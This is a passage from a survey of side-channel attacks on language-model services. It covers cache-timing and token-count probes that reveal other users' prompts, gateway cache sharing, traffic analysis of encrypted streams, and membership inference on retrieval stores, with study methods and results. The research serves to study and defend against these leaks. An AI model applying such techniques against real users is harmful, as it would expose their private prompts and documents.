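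Song and colleagues tested this with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, at its default similarity threshold of 0.8. The victim asked, in varying words, for an agenda for a meeting to discuss the treatment of a named person with a particular medical condition. The attacker knew the type of request and wanted to check for one combination of name and condition. In each round, the victim sent one request with that combination and four other requests. The researchers tested each kind of request 500 times.

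| What the victim had asked about | Flagged, one attack request | Flagged, five attack requests |
|---|---|---|
| The right name and condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| The right name, another condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Another name, the right condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The paper reports an average false-positive rate of 4.5% for one attack request and 5.6% for five. This average is low because half the wrong requests were about something unrelated. The second row is more relevant to an attacker who knows that Alice has asked about her health and wants to find out whether she has heart disease. If heart disease was one of ten equally likely conditions, a hit after five attack requests would raise its probability from 10% to about 41%. That is a substantial leak of private information, but the attacker would still be wrong more often than right.

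The experiment measured only response times, but a hit also returns the answer the system wrote for the other user, which might contain private details.

### Busy servers and noisy networks

Most of these tests ran on machines with little other traffic. Pennas and Guarnieri compared hits and misses and found that the difference in response time grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. At one request per second, hits were visibly faster with a 13-billion-parameter model once the opening was long enough. With a half-billion-parameter model there was no clear difference even for long openings, because the model could process them again so quickly. They name hardware as another factor, since it determines how long the skipped work would have taken.

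As the load on the larger model rose to between 10 and 40 requests per second, the difference in response time between hits and misses gradually disappeared. Most of the delay then came from requests waiting for one another.

Abu Bakar found a steep drop at a much lower load. He added artificial clients to a vLLM server that real users kept using during the test. With no extra clients, the cached request was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Two extra clients reduced this to 63%, and eight to 59%. The average gap between cached and uncached requests shrank from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.21 with two extra clients and 0.08 with eight.

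An attacker with a 63% success rate can improve it by repeating the measurement. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over nine pairs would be right 80% of the time, about as often as a single pair without the extra clients. But repeated measurements take time, and they work only while the victim's text stays in the cache. Two small trials with SGLang did not show the same drop in success rate, though they were inconclusive.

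Sun and Xiao found a way to measure cache hits that works much better under load. Serving programs work in steps, each of which can process a limited number of tokens. If a cache hit removes work from the queue, every request behind it moves forward by the same amount. On an idle server, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker places short requests around the guess and counts the steps in which they finish. A long queue delays all of these requests but doesn't change the count.

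To test this under realistic load, they replayed recorded production traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity. An attacker could tell from a single attempt whether a known text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. This means the attacker would be right at least 99% of the time if hits and misses were equally likely.

The signal can therefore remain detectable under load that hides it from simple timing measurements, but Sun and Xiao's method still needs a brief moment in which no one else's request arrives. They calculate that on their hardware, an attacker would get such a moment less than 80% of the time once other requests exceeded about ten per second. Pennas and Guarnieri's heavier loads began at about that rate, though the two teams used different models and processors. Sun and Xiao also tested for the presence of known texts, which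 is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt token by token. As described earlier, they looked for a related effect in commercial services and did not find it.

Other users' requests also push the victim's text out of the cache. In the experiment on system prompts, about 3,000 tokens of unrelated text cleared SGLang's cache under its default settings. The researchers used this to remove their own earlier guesses, but in a busy system with as little cache space, ordinary traffic would soon remove the victim's prompt too. PromptPeek recovered about the same length of prompt with up to 200 simulated users, and progressively less as more were added. Each simulated user sent only about 40 requests every three hours, so 200 of them together sent less than one request per second.

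Eviction may be less of an obstacle with newer models because they store less data per token. Against a Llama 3 model with a more compact cache, PromptPeek recovered all 153 role prompts in full. Another obstacle is that large services spread requests over many machines. An attacker's guess reveals nothing if it reaches a machine that hasn't processed the victim's prompt. Wu and colleagues left this problem to future work.

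The network also adds noise. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a hit on one token saves about 0.45 milliseconds. If network delays vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, it would take roughly 8,000 averaged measurements to reduce the error to about 2%, and each would require a fresh test because the guess enters the cache. A miss on a document of 12,000 tokens adds so much delay that one measurement may be enough. This is why the document test could work over the internet, while the researchers recovered system prompts token by token only on a local network.

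### Speculative decoding

If a service uses speculative decoding, the timing of the rest of an answer can reveal information even without a shared cache. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, describe the usual rule for accepting a drafted token. If the drafting process gives a token the probability q and the main model gives it p, the main model accepts it with probability

min(1, p / q).

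When the main model rejects a draft token, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies its own token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. Each round therefore produces L + 1 tokens, where L is the number of accepted draft tokens.

Suppose the draft is "the patient was readmitted" and the main model accepts the first three words but replaces the last with "discharged". If each word is one token, four tokens go out together. If the main model rejects the first word of the next draft, only one token goes out. Over a whole answer, the number of tokens sent at each step forms a sequence such as 4, 1, 3, 1, 5, which depends on how predictable each passage is. Someone on the network may be able to infer this sequence from packet sizes.

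In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used these sequences to recognise which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. They tested four drafting methods at two temperature settings. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random.

| Drafting method | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
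|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

At the higher temperature, the same prompt produces more varied answers and the pattern becomes harder to recognise, except with REST. The results are strong evidence that the pattern depends on the prompt. They don't show that anyone could read an unknown prompt from it, because identifying one of 50 prompts takes only 5.6 bits of information and real users don't choose their prompts from a list.

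Carlini and Nasr identified a conversation's topic, such as medical advice or coding help, with over 90% precision in open-source systems, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are actually about the topic, so it would fall if the topic were rarer than in the test. An attacker who could also influence the exchange recovered phone and credit-card numbers from messages in open-source systems.

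Drafts can also come from a store of existing text, as in REST. The system looks up the last few words of the answer in the store and proposes whatever followed them there. If the main model then accepts several tokens at once, the store must contain that passage. A user who steers the model towards particular phrases can therefore find out which ones the store contains. Wei and colleagues extracted confidential text this way at more than 25 tokens per second. This store is separate from the document store that a retrieval system searches, but an operator who filled it with internal letters to speed up similar answers would expose them. Users can detect drafts from this store only through the size or timing of what they receive, whereas the private drafts discussed earlier reached the cloud service as text.

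### Reading a local model's tokens from the processor cache

Running a model on one's own computer avoids a shared server and the network, but the model still shares the processor with other programs. In a 2025 experiment reported in *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues used this sharing to recover both prompts and answers from a local model.

A language model first converts each token into a vector by looking it up in a table with one row per token. This embedding table is part of the model, unlike the embeddings in a vector database. When the processor reads a row, it keeps a copy in the hardware cache, a small, fast memory. A spy program that shares the model file in memory can time its own reads of each row. A quick read means the model has just used that row, which identifies the token.

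This gives the attacker much more information than a prefix cache does. The spy program checks the whole vocabulary and detects which tokens the model used, so it doesn't have to guess a prompt and wait for a hit. The measurements miss some tokens and add some false ones. They also lose the order of the prompt's tokens, because the model looks them all up at nearly the same time, while the answer's tokens appear one by one.

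Gao and colleagues trained one language model to remove errors from the answer and another to put the prompt's tokens in order, using the corrected answer as a guide. In tests on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, the reconstructed answers differed from the originals by an average edit distance of 5.2%, and the prompts by 17.3%. Both had a cosine similarity of about 98% to the originals. As with the prompt-guessing attacks, part of this accuracy comes from patterns a language model has learned from ordinary sentences, so an unusual name or number may be less reliable than the averages suggest.

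The attacker must run a program on the victim's computer, but the program needs no special privileges. The CPU must also perform the table lookups, which is the default in common local set-ups even when a GPU handles the rest. On a recent Intel processor, the standard method of timing memory reads almost never identified the right rows, because the processor loads data in advance based on predictions of what programs will need. The attack worked there only after the researchers found a way around this feature.

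## Observations of live services through cache audits and encrypted traffic

The laboratory timing attacks worked because the researchers had put the attacker and the victim on the same cache. On a commercial service, the provider decides who shares a cache, and customers may not know whether they share one.

### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They needed response times for prompts that were certainly not in the cache and for prompts that probably were.

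To produce the certain misses, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which is 5,000 tokens for most models. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 letters is less than 1 in 10²⁵, so the cache could not already hold a useful part of a new prompt. To produce the likely hits, a "victim" account sent a random prompt between one and 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. If the accounts share a cache, the attacker's prompt usually produces a hit, unless the requests reach different machines.

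They collected 250 response times of each kind, in random order, and applied a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible waiting time, this test compares the share of likely hits that the service had answered by then with the share of misses. Let D be the largest lead that the likely hits ever have. Without a cache, the probability of a lead at least that large in samples of this size is approximately

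p ≈ e^(−250 D²).

Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if p was below 10⁻⁸, and they lowered the threshold further when they ran several tests on one service. This threshold almost rules out false alarms, but meeting it requires a lead of at least 27 percentage points. The test therefore can't detect a cache that produces hits in fewer than about a quarter of attempts, however fast those hits are.

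The researchers first sent the same prompt repeatedly from one account. If that revealed a cache, they tested prompts with different endings, then prompts from two users in the same organisation, and finally prompts from two unrelated accounts. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated users shared a cache.

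OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure shared a cache across organisations for the embedding model text-embedding-3-small. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. This matches both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the audit method works. Failing to detect a cache is weaker evidence that none exists, because DeepSeek's service reported cached tokens in its responses but was not measurably faster when it used them.

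Gu and colleagues measured how well an attacker could recognise a hit using average precision, which is the share of flagged requests that are real hits, averaged over all levels of strictness. Guessing would score about 0.5 here. Scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, and most were close to 0.8. They fell towards chance as the shared opening became shorter.

The researchers detected shared caches in the two embedding services only after the victim had sent the same prompt 25 times. A document that a stranger sent once would have been much harder to detect. The researchers also tried to extract unknown prompts token by token, but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token.

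Gu and colleagues concluded from response times that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not made public. The encoder responded faster to texts with a cached opening and a new ending. The embedding changed with the ending, so the service was not simply returning a stored vector. A prefix cache can reuse its saved results in this way only if the encoder is decoder-only, because in other designs the ending affects the values computed for every token. This leak exposes the company's secrets rather than its customers', although the design also meets one condition of the injectivity theorem described earlier.

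The researchers informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the study appeared. A test by Fahey in late 2025 suggests that the change at Fireworks lasted. He found no cache sharing between two accounts that connected to the service directly, though he tested a different model.

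### Gateways that put customers in one cache

Many customers use a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many providers. OpenRouter, one such gateway, reports more than 10 million users. It normally forwards their requests with its own credentials, so a provider that keeps a separate cache for each organisation treats all of OpenRouter's users as one organisation.

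For *CacheProbe*, Fahey tested three providers between 12 November and 8 December 2025. He used random prompts of 4,096 tokens, and the attacker's copy matched the first 3,891. For each set-up, he collected 250 pairs of cache hits and misses. He recorded response times and the number of cached tokens that the services reported.

| How the two accounts connected | OpenAI | Groq | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
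| Directly to the provider | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |
| Through OpenRouter, with its credentials | Cached tokens in 4.8% of requests | A hit in every response that reported a count | Faster responses, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Through OpenRouter, each with its own provider key | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |

The 4.8% for OpenAI is about 12 requests out of 250, while Fahey's rule for detection required hits in more than half of the requests. The hits still show sharing, because random prompts of this length don't match by accident, but an attacker would usually have missed the victim's prompt.

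The reported counts were often more informative than the timing. On Groq's own service, hits within one account took longer on average than misses (0.77 seconds versus 0.46), although the counts confirmed they were hits.

Supplying one's own provider key removed the sharing, but it may also change the route a request takes and the capacity it draws on. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences mattered. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, changed one component at a time. Each of their tests consisted of four requests:

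1. Alice sends a new random prompt.
2. Bob sends the same prompt.
3. Alice sends it again.
4. Bob sends an unrelated prompt.

If Bob can read Alice's cache, the service reports 0, h, h and 0 cached tokens for the four requests, where h is the length of the reused opening. If he can't, it reports 0, 0, h and 0. Alice's second request confirms that the cache was working, so a broken cache isn't mistaken for a private one. Bob's unrelated prompt confirms that the service doesn't report hits for everything.

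The researchers ran this test on five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API), each connected to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. They deliberately gave both customers the same provider key. Bob could read Alice's cache in all ten combinations. The test shows how the leak arises, but not how often operators set up their gateways this way.

The programs' default settings suggest that the arrangement is realistic. None of the five assigns a customer to a particular provider key unless the operator sets it to. Three choose a key again for every request, so buying more keys spreads each customer's prompts over more caches.

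Operators also can't get unlimited separate caches. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and sets up more organisations only on request. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own service, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with one Anthropic organisation and more than 100 customers therefore has to put some customers in the same workspace, where they share a cache.

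When Sun and colleagues gave the two customers separate provider accounts, the leak disappeared in both gateways where they tried this. Knowing which gateway a service uses reveals little about the risk. For example, one version of Sub2API kept customers apart when it used its own connection to Grok models, but not when it used its general OpenAI-style connection. If requests pass through two gateways in a row, the second can undo the separation made by the first, though each arrangement was tested only once with a real provider.

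They also tested third-party gateways. On one OpenRouter route, Bob read Alice's cache in all five tests with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five with separate keys. They then turned to the 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily rankings of the most-used models during one week in the summer of 2026. They found cache sharing for 12 models and none on the tested route for one. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four.

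The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the traffic to all 28. This figure does not measure the share of traffic exposed, because OpenRouter can send requests for one model along several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

Five of six smaller commercial gateways also showed sharing at least once. In two of the five it was rare, with three positive results in 17 valid tests. Rotation between several provider keys could explain the low rate. In a test pool with two keys, Bob read Alice's cache all three times the gateway chose the same key for both, and none of the three times it chose different keys.

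Fahey reported his findings to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of his paper in December. The company acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code. He invited its team to view it but received no response. Results from the following summer show that the problem persisted.

### From a shared cache to a stranger's prompt

As in the laboratory tests, a cache hit only confirms that someone sent a text the attacker already has. If the hospital's chatbot used a gateway like this, an outsider testing for a discharge letter would need an exact copy of the start of the prompt, including the hospital's standing instructions. A hit would not identify the customer who sent the prompt.

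Programming assistants make the opening of a prompt easier to obtain because they place the same long instructions before every user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published sets of instructions for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an outsider could reproduce exactly, enough to meet the minimum length for caching. An attacker could then add guesses about the private text that follows.

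In one experiment, researchers used a commercial gateway's count of cached tokens to recover text that the attacker didn't know. The victim, a second account belonging to the researchers, sent an opening of about 960 words followed by eight secret words. The attacker knew the opening and that each secret word was one of four possibilities. The count rose by one for each correct guess.

The researchers' own guesses also affected the cache, so they repeated each guess after a similar opening that the victim had never sent, then subtracted one count from the other to isolate the victim's contribution. They got all eight words right, which would happen by chance once in 65,536 attempts. When they repeated the procedure without the victim, the four options tied at every position. This is convincing evidence that the information came from the victim's prompt.

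The secret contained 16 bits of information, less than a random six-digit code. The experiment took less than a minute and 258 requests, including the repetition without the victim. Larger searches soon require many more requests. The researchers estimate 136,034 requests for a 12-word cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrase drawn from a public list of 2,048 words, with about half of them used for the attack itself.

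The method also depends on fine-grained token counts. Of 11 Grok models on one gateway, only one showed a clear increase of one token at each of the three positions tested. Four others did so only part of the time, and for two, counts were available only in blocks of 128 tokens. In simulations with 192 secret words, rounding counts down to multiples of eight left only 16 or 17 words identifiable.

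Two attempts with eight options per word stopped early because one response in each had not used the cache. By then the researchers had tested seven positions, and the correct word had stood out at all of them, so an attacker willing to accept some errors might have continued. Sun and colleagues found no commercial service from which they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

They could not have relied on timing instead. In 380 response times they had already collected, cache hits and misses were almost indistinguishable (AUC 0.52). Those measurements didn't isolate the time to first token, so an experiment that did might find a stronger signal.

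### How streaming reveals the length of words

An internet provider, an employer or someone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to observe a service's encrypted traffic without having an account or guessing the prompt. Encryption usually adds only a constant amount to the length of each message, so if a service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, the message sizes reveal the number of characters in each token. Some services instead send the whole answer so far with every new token, and the observer can then find the new token's length by subtracting the size of the previous message.

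According to The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025), a token is usually one to seven characters long, with an average of about four and a half in English. Suppose each word is one token, including any space before it. The answers "take one tablet" and "skip one tablet" then both have token lengths of 4, 4, 7. An observer has to use the surrounding text and general knowledge to choose between them.

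Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained language models to make this choice in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). They used the first answers from about 570,000 conversations with GPT-4, holding out 10,000 for testing, and divided each answer into segments of roughly a sentence. One model reconstructed the first segment from its token lengths. A second model reconstructed each later segment from its token lengths and the reconstruction of the segment before it.

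The study's best-known figures, 29% of answers reconstructed accurately and 55% with the topic identified, apply only to the first segment. The results for whole answers were much lower:

| Result | First segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity above 0.5, counted as the right topic | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Cosine similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Identical to the original | 13.8% | 0.3% |

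First segments are easier to infer because chatbots often begin with stock phrases. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, its success rate on first segments fell from 54.5% to 5%. An attacker could easily get suitable training data by using the same chatbot or downloading published conversations.

The rule for counting a topic as correct is too lenient for private matters. One reconstruction changed a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep. It counted as a success, with a similarity of 0.66, although an observer would have learned the wrong medical concern.

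Weiss and colleagues also tested traffic from live services. Under the best conditions, they identified the topic of the first segment in 38% of answers from ChatGPT in a browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, although they had trained only on GPT-4's answers. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Eleven of the 16 services they examined exposed token lengths.

These numbers describe the services as they were in early 2024. The researchers contacted all the vendors they had examined. Cloudflare responded with *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, and according to *Whisper Leak*, it added text of random length to each streamed message. The same paper reports that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding only after they received its findings in 2025.

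### Recognising a topic from packet sizes and gaps

*Whisper Leak*, by two researchers at Microsoft, tests whether an observer can pick out conversations about one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing an answer. This can work even when a service sends several tokens together, because the sequence of packet sizes and gaps between packets may still be characteristic of the topic.

Their target question was whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of it with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from the major providers. As controls, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical, which kept cached prompts from affecting the timing. They trained the classifiers on 80 versions of the target question and tested them on the other 20.

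The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, the same measure as the average precision in the cache audit. According to the paper, guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models and between 71% and 93% for the other 11. The lowest scores were for models from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

For most of the highest-scoring models, packet sizes alone were enough. Mistral's large model reached 100% from sizes but only 64% from timing. For Google's and Anthropic's models, which sent several tokens per message, timing was about as informative as size.

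The classifiers may have learned to recognise a typical answer more than a topic. Most of the 100 questions have nearly the same answer, that money laundering is a crime. The controls covered many subjects, so few of their answers would have resembled that one as closely as an answer about tax evasion would. The experiment doesn't show how well an observer could separate neighbouring topics or recognise a broad one such as health.

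The paper also projects the results to a realistic setting in which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision is 100% when the classifier finds between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. For eight of these models, it stays at 100% when the classifier finds half of them.

This projection is much less certain than the figure suggests. For four models, the projected precision is 100% when the classifier finds 20% of the target conversations and 10.5% when it finds half. One false alarm among about 2,300 controls would produce that 10.5%, so the test probably included about that many controls. The 100% precision then means that the classifier raised no false alarms in roughly 2,300 conversations.

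With no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 13 false alarms. If the classifier found 20% of the target conversations, the precision would be

0.2 / (0.2 + 13) ≈ 1.5%.

The true precision could lie anywhere between these extremes, and the researchers advise interpreting the results cautiously. An observer who watched the same person for weeks could combine several weak alarms. In a larger experiment with one model, the scores kept rising as more recorded conversations were used for training.

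The researchers began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. The published scores for the 28 models all predate these changes, so they overstate what the same classifiers would achieve against those four providers.

### The 2026 benchmark

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) replaced the single target topic with six kinds of request: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial prompts. They ran ten downloaded models on their own equipment and recorded the encrypted traffic, so the study is a controlled experiment rather than an observation of commercial services, despite the word "cloud" in its full title.

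The experiment used ten prompts for each of six categories and sent each prompt 100 times to each model, for 60,000 recordings in total. For each model, a classifier trained on recordings of 48 prompts had to categorise recordings of the other 12. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Traffic available to the classifier | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Responses only | 67.4% |
| Requests only | 51.7% |
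| Both | 65.1% |

The paper's abstract gives 76.7% for this task, but its detailed results give 67.4%.

The 51.7% from requests reflects prompt length. The median encrypted request was 78 bytes in one category and 1,388 in another, probably because a request for a summary includes the text to summarise. A user who wrote longer or shorter prompts could easily mislead such a classifier.

The 67.4% from responses is better evidence that the traffic reflects the task itself, because the classifier didn't use the requests and was tested on prompts that weren't in its training data. It most often confused code with mathematics, both of which tend to produce answers in several steps. The main weakness is that the 60,000 recordings come from only 60 prompts. Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how much its traffic varies, but ten prompts can't represent everything people ask about a subject. Every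 recording also belonged to one of the six categories the classifier could choose from, whereas a real observer would encounter many other requests.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, such as contract analysis or clinical reasoning, about 85% of the time. When it had the traffic of only one agent in the team, it was still right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated. An observer could therefore learn what kind of work an organisation's agents are doing from only part of their traffic.

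### Stored documents and real-world misuse

Encrypted traffic can reveal what a conversation is about, and sometimes part of its wording, but none of these studies recovered a stored document from it. When the hospital's chatbot searches its database, someone watching the nurse's connection normally can't see the search, only the packets that carry the question and the answer. Parts of a discharge letter could leak this way if the answer repeated them, but in 2024 Weiss and colleagues reconstructed only 0.3% of whole answers perfectly.

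More recent methods may recover more than a conversation's topic. Pouryousef and colleagues describe NetEcho, a 2025 attack, as reconstructing both prompts and responses by probing a service in advance and matching traffic to text. That would be a more serious leak, but it would expose only the conversation, not the rest of the document store.

None of these studies reports that anyone has used a cache probe or traffic analysis of this kind against real users. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because recording encrypted packets leaves no trace in the service's logs and a cache probe can look like an ordinary request.

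## Black-box tests for documents in a retrieval system

A user who can't time responses or watch the network may still find out what is in a private document store. The user asks a question that only a particular document answers, then compares the reply with what the system would say without that document. This is membership inference on the document store rather than on training data. Unlike the attack for identifying an encoder, it doesn't require a list of the retrieved documents.

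### Five questions about a leaflet

Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers patients' questions from a private document store. The clinic has not announced that it will offer colonoscopies, but a competitor has obtained a draft leaflet about them. If the leaflet is in the store, the clinic is probably about to start offering them.

The leaflet tells patients to use the Mill Lane entrance, so the competitor asks the chatbot which entrance colonoscopy patients should use. A system with the leaflet will probably name Mill Lane, while one without it will guess or reply that it doesn't know. The leaflet also tells patients to stop taking iron tablets seven days beforehand. A correct answer about the tablets is much weaker evidence that the system has the leaflet, because this is common advice that the language model probably learned in training.

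Let p₁ be the probability of a correct answer if the leaflet is in the store, and p₀ the probability if it isn't. If the competitor asks n independent questions and gets S correct answers, the odds that the leaflet is in the store change by a factor of

(p₁ / p₀)^S × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^(n−S).

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.2, four correct answers out of five multiply the odds by 51. A competitor who started with a 1% suspicion should raise that to 34%. If the questions are so general that p₀ is 0.8, the same four correct answers multiply the odds by 0.8, so they count slightly against the leaflet being there. The competitor could reduce this problem by first asking public models the questions and dropping any they answer correctly.

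Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *Five Queries Are Enough* to show that counting successes is the best possible test at any given false-positive rate, provided the answers are independent. With an older version of the leaflet, the answers would not be independent, because that version could supply all five.

### From similar wording to entailment

The first attacks, in 2024, were easy to recognise. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. One asked the system directly whether a passage appeared in its context. Another submitted the first half of a document and used BLEU to measure how closely the response matched the document. The third blanked out words and counted how many the system restored. When Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o look for such probes, it flagged 63% to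 100% of the queries, depending on the attack.

One attack asks 30 ordinary yes-or-no questions, each preceded by a short description of the document's subject to help the system retrieve it. The score is the share of correct answers minus a penalty for each "I don't know". GPT-4o flagged only 1.2% of these queries.

Similarity is the weakest of these signals, because an answer can resemble a document just by being about the same subject. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a system replied that the excerpts lacked detail about which flame retardants act like oestrogen. The reply had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the target document, even though it contained none of the document's findings.

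Logical entailment is stricter. A document entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the document is. "500 mg twice daily" entails "1 g per day", although the wording is different. But entailment doesn't show where a statement came from, since the leaflet entails the advice about iron tablets even when the model learned that advice in training.

### The five-query test

Nguyen and colleagues had a small OpenAI model write five open questions about different parts of each document. They put a summary of the document before each question. A second model, trained to recognise entailment, checked each sentence of the system's answers against the document. A question scores 1 if the document entails at least one sentence of the answer, and loses a point if the answer contains a refusal. The membership score is the average over the five questions. The attacker needs the document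 and ordinary user access to the system.

The stores came from three public collections, mostly of research abstracts: NFCorpus (medicine), SCIDOCS (science) and TREC-COVID. The researchers tested 1,000 documents inside each store (members) and 1,000 outside it. The system retrieved three documents per question. Naseh and colleagues had used the same collections and the same four generators (the language models that write the answers), so their results are roughly comparable. Each cell shows the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate, first with five open questions and then with 30 yes-or-no questions.

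| Generator | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 78% / 90% | 91% / 89% | 71% / 52% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 36% / 51% | 62% / 67% | 31% / 29% |
| Command R (7 billion) | 42% / 83% | 88% / 91% | 50% / 30% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 34% / 62% | 31% / 76% | 33% / 26% |

The older attack did better in 7 of the 12 cases, even though Naseh and colleagues' system reworded every query before searching. The newer attack's advantage is that it needs a sixth as many queries.

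Nguyen and colleagues report a much larger lead because they limited the older attack to five questions as well. With that limit, the older attack found no members at a 1% false-positive rate in 11 of the 12 cases. But a system that guesses the answers to five yes-or-no questions gets them all right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). If non-members get perfect scores that often, no threshold can keep false positives to 1% and still flag anything.

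### Exam questions

Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, set the system an exam of 28 questions about each document. There are usually seven of each type: fill-in-the-blank, single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false. A language model writes them from details such as numbers, names and definitions, and a program marks the answers. The score out of 100 is

S = 31.2 F + 21.4 C + 30.0 M + 17.4 T,

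where F, C, M and T are the shares of correct answers for the four types in that order. A system that guessed would average roughly 16 to 19 points, and the attack's default threshold is 62.2.

Guan and colleagues used the same three collections but removed duplicates and very short documents. They put 60% of the remaining documents in the store, then tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The generators were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the attacker again saw only their answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the exam found 91% to 99.8% of the members, and at 0.5% it found 82% to 99.8%.

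These are the highest scores of any test discussed here, but the 0.5% false-positive rate is based on only five wrongly flagged documents among 1,000 non-members, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. If one candidate document in 100 were in the store, and the test found 99.8% of members, 67% of the documents it flagged would be members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but only 46% at 1.2%.

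### Openings of retrieved examples

Some systems retrieve worked examples to show the model how to do a task, which is called in-context learning. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies a service that stores examples, each made up of a passage, a question and its answer. When a user submits a passage and a question, the service finds the example with the most similar passage and puts it in the prompt.

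The attacker submits the question with only the opening of the passage, then repeats this with longer openings. Suppose the question is why a patient returned to hospital, and the passage gives the reason in its last sentence. If the service answers correctly after seeing ten words, it has probably retrieved the complete example. The score is

ℓ = Σᵢ f(aᵢ, a) / i,

where aᵢ is the service's answer when it has the first i words, a is the correct answer, and f measures their similarity. Dividing by i gives short openings more weight. For a 100-word passage tested at every length, the first ten openings carry 56% of the total weight.

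In a second attack, the attacker asks the service to predict the next word after each opening. The attacker also runs a local reference model whose probabilities are visible, and learns from it how the similarity between predicted and true words relates to the true word's probability. The attacker then uses this relationship to estimate the service's hidden probabilities, and the average logarithm of these estimates is the score. The attack requires a service that continues raw text and allows one-token outputs.

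The stores held about 18,900 examples from SQuAD (Wikipedia), 4,600 from SQuADShifts (mixed sources) and 11,000 from NewsQA (CNN articles). The researchers tested 1,000 passages each for SQuAD and SQuADShifts and 574 for NewsQA, once with the passage in the store and once without it. Using the same passages in both conditions held constant anything the model had learned about them in training.

In the main tests, the attacker had only a paraphrase of each passage, made by a language model that swapped active and passive voice and replaced words with synonyms. The table shows how paraphrasing affected the answer-only attack on two small models.

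| Store and model | AUC, paraphrase | AUC, exact text | Members found at 1% false positives, paraphrase | Members found at 1% false positives, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Gemma 2B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| SQuAD, Pythia 1.4B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| SQuADShifts, Gemma 2B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| SQuADShifts, Pythia 1.4B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| NewsQA, Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 26.5% | 24.1% |
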